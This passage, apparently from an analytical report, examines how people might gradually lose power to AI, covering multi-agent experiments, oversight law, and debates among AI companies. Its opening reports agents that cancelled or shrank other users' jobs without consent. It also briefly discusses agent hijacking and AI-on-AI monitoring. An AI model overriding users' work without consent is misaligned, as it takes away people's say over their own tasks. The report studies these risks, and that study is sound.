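The agents' failures may be familiar to people who have worked on a committee. In the computing-budget setting, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5's agents took any action in groups of four, but only 10% in groups of sixteen. Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without their consent four to seven times per run. Opus 5 never did so. Runs with this interference usually produced better results for the group than runs of the same scenario without it.

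In that last result, the group got more done, but the users whose jobs disappeared had no say. The single agent involves the same trade-off. It did better partly because it ranked everyone's jobs by importance, and the researchers had decided how much each job was worth. In a real office or town, people would argue about that, and whoever settled the argument would have a great deal of power. Groups may therefore choose a central AI because it works better and give up some control as a side effect.

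But Paliskara and colleagues also found that separate agents could match or beat the single one when they had rules to follow. In the clinic, the agents needed firmer instructions about booking urgent patients. In the software queue, they needed an agreed order of priority. For group orders, the software blocked checkout until an agent had read its messages. When the researchers reran Opus 5's failed orders with this check, 73% met the request, compared with 45.5% in reruns without it. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out the hopeful case, but that case needs shared rules as well as good agents. Paliskara and colleagues warn that nobody may be able to impose such rules where agents meet by chance.

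### What the critics say

People who no longer work already keep a good deal of power. Pensioners live on savings, state pensions and investments, and they vote. Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument expect everyone to be able to do the same, with AI advisers managing their money. Their case was weaker while the leading AI companies were private, because the law kept most Americans from buying shares in them. Anthropic removed part of that obstacle when it went public in November 2026, but that doesn't help people with no savings to invest.

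Defenders of the theory reply that property rights are worth something only while the state enforces them. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses his pension may have nothing. If everybody lived like a pensioner, everybody would depend on courts and governments that no longer needed their labour. Property is therefore a poor substitute for political power, and people would need the vote to protect what they own.

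Some argue that voters could keep their formal rights but lose their power, with AI systems writing the laws and officials approving them unread. They compare this to the British crown. The tax office still collects money in the king's name, but he doesn't set the rates or decide how to spend it. Critics answer that kings lost their power through open conflict. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, who was then executed, and James II lost his throne. A transfer of power from people to machines might also provoke open conflict, and people would then notice it in time to resist.

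In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues' account mainly leaves out resistance. The feedback they describe only makes things worse, as if societies never reflected on their situation or organised against it. Beliefs about the future can also change it. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. In the same way, people who expect AI to make them powerless may mobilise long before it could. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity" because the expectation of superintelligence would cause it, even if superintelligence never arrived.

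Opposition had begun to appear by the end of 2026. Mills reports that Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, argued that God gave dominion over the Earth to people, "not to robots, not to agents". Some AI leaders worried in private about a political backlash. This is good evidence that people would not lose power without resisting. But people resist most effectively while they can still strike, so their opposition would be much weaker after AI had replaced them.

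*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the convincing versions of the theory depend either on AI that doesn't do what its owners want or on a few people taking power for themselves. If AI does what its owners want, it is hard to see how the heads of governments and leading AI companies could lose control. That may be right, but everyone else would still lose their influence if a few people took power.

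Critics also expect AI that is loyal to its users to warn them when they might lose power. Anyone could ask an AI adviser how a new law would affect their influence, and vote accordingly. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates that can represent people's interests. But a warning doesn't remove the pressure to compete. A government might understand that a robot army would weaken its citizens' hold over it, and still build one because a rival had.

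Governments will also have AI, and it matters whom that AI obeys. If it serves the state as an institution, elected politicians may end up approving decisions they had no part in. If it serves the president personally, the president no longer needs officials who might refuse an order. Voters' own advisers could point out either problem, but fixing it would take laws about what the government's AI may do and who can inspect it. Critics are right that people need not lose power when they stop working, but people would have to protect that power deliberately, because being needed would no longer protect it.

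### The quarrel between AI companies

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. In a Harvard lecture the month before, Ball had described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson, he said people in the industry accept this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

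Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote on 22 November, two days after Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He did not name Anthropic, and neither did Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said earlier that month that curing cancer in exchange for all future "agency and control" would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

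Mills did name it, in an Axios report on 25 November. People familiar with the company's internal discussions told her that some employees had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. She also cited past remarks by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had told the New York Times in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

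Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compared government by AI to autocracy, whose supporters have always promised faster and better decisions. Even if they were right, he wrote, society should never give up self-determination for efficiency. He called turning governance over to AI "a terrible idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He thought letting AI do particular tasks by itself, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, was different and could save many lives.

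Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Suleyman reportedly agreed with his criticism of the slogans (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

The charge has some merit, since OpenAI and Meta both sell assistants that take over more and more of their users' tasks. But it also applies to Anthropic. Anthropic says in its stock market filing that each version of Claude directly speeds up work on the next, and Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Amodei accepted that "we may want limits" on AI that builds its own successors, but did not say where to set them.

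Amodei can answer the accusation that he wants AI to rule by distinguishing between governing and doing tasks. But this distinction doesn't resolve the problem of the company Ball describes, which never decides to put AI in charge. Its managers hand over research, then contracts, then investment, each for a sensible reason, and end up with nothing to decide. The distinction can also be hard to apply. In a 2024 essay, Amodei suggested that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people, perhaps based on human values, and distributing resources is a large part of what governments do.

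Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks that most AI companies know people don't want a handover to AI and that none has a better plan. The only alternative he doesn't consider worse is not building superintelligent AI. The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more hopeful. He proposes that people use trusted AI to monitor other AI and keep it from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. According to Mowshowitz, Barak accepts that this won't work on the industry's current path. It would require a cap on the speed of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one.

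## Can augmentation be made to last by choice?

Capping the speed of AI progress, as Barak suggests, and building AI to work with people instead of replacing them would both be deliberate choices, but they can't make much difference if technology has a direction of its own. Suleyman and Bhaskar's "seemingly immutable law" is that useful technologies get cheaper and spread, but it doesn't cover how they affect the people who use them. Looms, which do a weaver's work, spread, and so did microscopes, which let biologists see what nobody could see before. AI will augment people whatever they choose, so the question is whether they can choose a kind of AI that they will go on improving.

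### The Turing Trap

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) argues that the makers of AI have chosen badly by focusing too much on imitating people and too little on augmenting them. The trap is named after Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. The better machines imitate people, the more easily they can replace workers. Workers then lose bargaining power to whoever controls the machines, and with it the means to change the arrangement. Part of the reason is that a company can own and copy the knowledge stored in a model, which it can't do with the knowledge in a nurse's head.

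Brynjolfsson thinks three groups lean too far towards automation. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the task is possible. Managers can replace a worker with a machine without reorganising the business, and can easily measure the saving. Governments tax wages more heavily than capital. An American employer owes $7,650 in payroll tax on a $100,000 salary but none on $100,000 of AI.

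He would tax the two equally, or even favour wages, and leave firms to work out which uses of AI augment people. This is sensible, but the effect may be small. If the price of AI falls 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated, it drops about 7% every ten days, which would cancel the payroll tax difference almost at once. Even a tax that doubled the price would delay a firm's decision by little more than three months. Taxes would matter more where most of the cost of AI is the staff time to install and check it.

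Brynjolfsson's case for augmentation rests on a thought experiment in which the mythical inventor Daedalus automates all the work of ancient Greece, including herding sheep, making pots and burning incense for the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and goods like pottery, but nothing like modern health or living standards. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, and 60% of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940.

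Brynjolfsson makes a good argument for inventing new things instead of making old ones cheaper, but it doesn't show that people will always have to help. He measures augmentation by comparing what people and machines can do together with what people can do alone. That comparison doesn't show whether machines could do the new things by themselves, a question that was easier to set aside in 2022, before AI had begun to settle famous open problems in mathematics.

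In *Rebalancing AI*, Acemoğlu and Johnson (2023) explain why rising productivity needn't help workers. Suppose ten people make 100 chairs a day, and a machine then lets two people make the same number. Average output per worker rises from 10 chairs to 50, but a third worker would add nothing, so the firm has no reason to hire one. Acemoğlu and Johnson want governments to direct AI towards complementing workers and creating new tasks for them.

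### What researchers could build instead

*Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) offers a research agenda for making augmentation last. Gabriel Unger, an economist at Stanford, and Narayanan think most of Silicon Valley assumes that AI naturally tends towards automation. They accept that automation is sometimes good, but think too much research goes into it, partly because of economic incentives and partly because of the culture of computer science.

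They would build "white box" agents, which show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties so that a person can step in partway through. Programmers already have something like this, because coding agents write source code that people can read. If those agents produced only finished programs in machine code, programmers could accept or reject the result but would struggle to repair it. Developers can train agents on millions of public records of how programmers build software step by step, but law, medicine and many sciences have no equivalent.

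Unger and Narayanan also want agents quick enough for conversation. If a colleague left the room for 20 minutes after every question, you would be delegating to them rather than talking with them. They want people to be able to steer an agent throughout a task, instead of giving an instruction and coming back to check the result.

White-box agents could fix one cause of failure. By listing their evidence, they would help people avoid counting the same evidence twice, which is the mistake in Amin and colleagues' model. But the benefit shrinks as the AI's advantage over people grows. Even with perfect information about the AI's reasoning, the estate agent with a variance of 100 could improve on the AI's estimates by only 1%.

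The records needed to train such agents could also speed up automation. Unger and Narayanan cite as examples Mercor, which collects this kind of data, and Meta, which they say studies its own employees in order to replace them. A law firm that recorded every step of its lawyers' reasoning to build a better assistant would have much of what it needed to train an AI to replace them.

Their economic argument is that some attempts to automate all labour look unpromising, and that a small but growing number of businesses are turning to collaboration after disappointing results. They want to steer AI mainly through the market. That can work as long as people improve the results, because firms that keep them will do better. Once people stop adding anything, competition will favour firms that remove them.

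### In charge but not needed

Suleyman's ten proposals from 2023 are about controlling AI, and none would make it depend on human help. *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* lists them. They include a large programme of safety research, audits of what models can do, and using the shortage of advanced chips to gain time. He wants critics to help build AI, and companies to have motives besides profit and to admit when something isn't working. He also wants governments to learn enough to regulate AI, treaties to stop the most dangerous abilities from spreading, and a public movement to demand controls. His last proposal is to look for a new, fairly stable arrangement instead of relying too much on delay.

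In November 2025 Suleyman named his aim at Microsoft "humanist superintelligence". *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes it as AI that far exceeds human ability but stays within limits, mostly works in particular fields, and always serves people. Suleyman told Mogilko that containment means AI with a limited scope that checks in with its users, answers to them and asks for approval for some actions. He compared this with the seat belts, speed limits and driving lessons that society introduced for cars.

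Mogilko asked whether AI might find a gap in the market, build the website, launch the advertising and run the business. Suleyman replied that this would "definitely happen", according to The Singju Post, and then discussed guardrails. If it did happen, Mogilko would own the business and approve its main decisions, but she might not improve any of them.

His own example of the approach is MAI-DxO, a medical system. By his figures, it solved 85% of a set of very hard diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solved about 20% at best. A doctor could approve each of its diagnoses and stay fully in charge without improving them.

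Suleyman hopes such AI will "support and grow human roles", but limiting its scope doesn't guarantee this. A chess engine only analyses chess and stops when told to, yet it has left even strong players with little to add. Narrow systems do leave people the work of connecting them, such as deciding whether a frail patient would want the treatment a diagnosis suggests.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) takes a stricter position than Suleyman does, particularly against agents that can write and run their own code beyond preset limits. One of its reasons is that an outsider could hijack an agent and use it to steal private information. Such a ban would keep people involved for safety, whether or not they improved the work.

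### Laws that require a person

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. Under *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, overrule them and stop them. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

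Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. For most high-risk AI, it will be enough for someone to monitor the system and be able to intervene. The exception is AI that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exemptions for police and border control.

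These rules are not yet in force. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists their start date as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that lawmakers postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Most systems on sale before those dates will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, though a separate rule covers public authorities' systems.

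Regulators will also have to decide what counts as effective oversight. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), it is still hard to define when overseers understand a system well enough or recognise their own automation bias. A company could test its overseers by planting errors, as Armstrong and Shah suggest, but it would be easier to show an inspector that someone had signed off on every decision.

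Italy and Illinois go further by reserving some work for people. Italy's 2025 AI law reserves interpreting the law, assessing the facts and making rulings for judges, but allows AI to help run the courts, according to Orrick's *Italy’s Comprehensive New AI Law* (2025). In professions such as law, AI may only support the work. MediaLaws' *Trust at the core* explains that the professional's own intellectual work must prevail, and the client must be told about the AI. If AI drafts a contract in a minute and a lawyer spends an hour reading it, it will be hard to tell whether the lawyer's own work prevailed.

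The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy in the state. They may use AI to book appointments or keep notes, but AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect their emotions or make therapeutic decisions by itself. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. The state regulator's announcement, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (IDFPR, 2025), says the law will protect patients and "the jobs" of therapists, but it can do both only while human therapists are safer than AI.

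### When a required check does harm

Suppose a town uses AI to decide 1,000 claims for housing benefit, and the law requires an official to check every decision. The official corrects half of the AI's mistakes but also overturns 2% of its correct decisions.

| AI's mistakes | Official corrects | Official adds | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| 40 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

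When the AI makes 100 mistakes, the check prevents almost a third of them. When it makes 20, the check raises the total to 30, although the official is as good as before. If e is the AI's error rate, c the share of its mistakes that the official corrects, and f the share of correct decisions that the official overturns, then:

- error rate after the check = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f
- the check helps only if e is greater than f / (c + f)

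Here the threshold is 0.02/0.52, or about 3.8%. Below that, an official who approved everything without reading it would leave fewer mistakes than a careful one, but the town would be paying the official only to sign.

In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), an essay for The Atlantic, Autor and James Manyika describe a 2024 MIT study in which radiologists' diagnoses became less accurate when they used the AI tool CheXpert, even though the tool outperformed two-thirds of the radiologists.

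A better rule would tell the official which claims to check. Suppose the AI makes 20 mistakes but can pick out the 100 claims it is least sure about, and 15 of the mistakes are among them. If the official checks only those claims, at the same standard, about 14 mistakes will remain instead of 20. The town could also have the official check only refusals, because wrongly refusing a family help with the rent may be much worse than wrongly granting it. The town might also accept a few more mistakes so that someone has to answer for each decision, as long as it knows how many it is accepting.

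### Buying time

Slowing AI down would keep people useful for longer without changing how they work with it. Anthropic is delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and its rivals haven't agreed to wait.

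If all the leading companies paused together, they would gain far more time. But a pause only postpones the point at which people stop adding anything. Each year of delay lets more workers retire before AI can replace them, which is worthwhile but doesn't help anyone starting a career.

A permanent ban could in principle do more. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) makes the main complaint against the bill. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

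Lawmakers would have to decide how much to forbid. A ban on AI that beats people at everything might still allow one system that beats every accountant and another that beats every translator. A ban broad enough to protect accountants and translators would also take away tools that people use now. An American law also wouldn't bind Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are only months behind, though it might slow them if they depend heavily on learning from American models.

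### What if competitors drop the human?

A company or country that keeps people involved may lose to one that removes them and works faster and more cheaply. Suleyman acknowledges this "collective action problem", in which less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely. According to Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability. But its customers can buy maximum capability elsewhere. In 2023 Suleyman used similar reasoning to defend building ever larger models himself, saying that others would be no less likely to build them if he stayed out.

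*Why Companies That Choose AI Augmentation Over Automation May Win in the Long Run* (2026) predicts that automation will bring early gains but that augmentation may do better later. Few companies seem to be testing this. The article cites a survey of about 80,000 workers in eight countries, who mostly spent the time AI saved them on more of the same tasks or on other projects. More creative work and more contact with clients were not among the top five uses. The prediction also depends on people still having something to add by the time the later gains are due.

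Competition matters least where people want the human activity itself. Cars have been faster than runners for more than a century, but no marathon lets them compete, because hardly anyone would care which car won. Chess tournaments ban engines for the same reason. These rules don't depend on people being better than machines. An organiser who allowed engines would gain no advantage over other organisers, because the event would be a different one with fewer spectators.

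Courts also face little competition, since no rival firm can offer to try criminal cases for less money, and defendants have good reason to want a person to be accountable for the sentence. Copyright can give companies a commercial reason to involve people. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Italy's new law protects works made with AI only if they result from the author's own intellectual work. An Italian publisher that removed the author entirely could therefore lose the right to stop others from copying its books.

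Therapy is a harder case. The Illinois law binds every provider in the state, so no therapist there should lose clients to a licensed rival who uses a chatbot instead. But it punishes only people who offer therapy, so someone in Chicago can still talk to a general-purpose chatbot about a divorce. The law is easy to defend while clients can't tell good AI therapy from bad. If AI therapy became clearly better and cheaper, the law would last only as long as voters were willing to pay more for a human therapist or go without one.

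These defences mostly fail where only the output matters. Patients don't mind who designed a drug if it works. If chemists slowed the search down, a company that kept them would lose to one that didn't, and a country that required them could lose its drug industry. A treaty among all the main producers might prevent this, but it would be a bad one if it delayed cures to keep chemists employed.

People could also try to keep up by improving their own abilities, for example with brain-computer interfaces, which are implants that pass signals from the brain to a computer. In 2026 these were still mainly experimental medical devices for people with paralysis, and Neuralink had implanted its device in only about 20 people by early that year. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett and colleagues, 2023) describes an implant that decoded the attempted speech of a woman who could no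 longer speak intelligibly. She reached 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation, and nearly a quarter of the words were wrong. This could transform her life, but it restores part of a lost ability and doesn't make a healthy person think better. A faster connection to a computer also doesn't help someone who has nothing to add to the AI's work. Even if an implant halved the estate agent's errors, the gain over the AI would last only until the AI halved its own errors.
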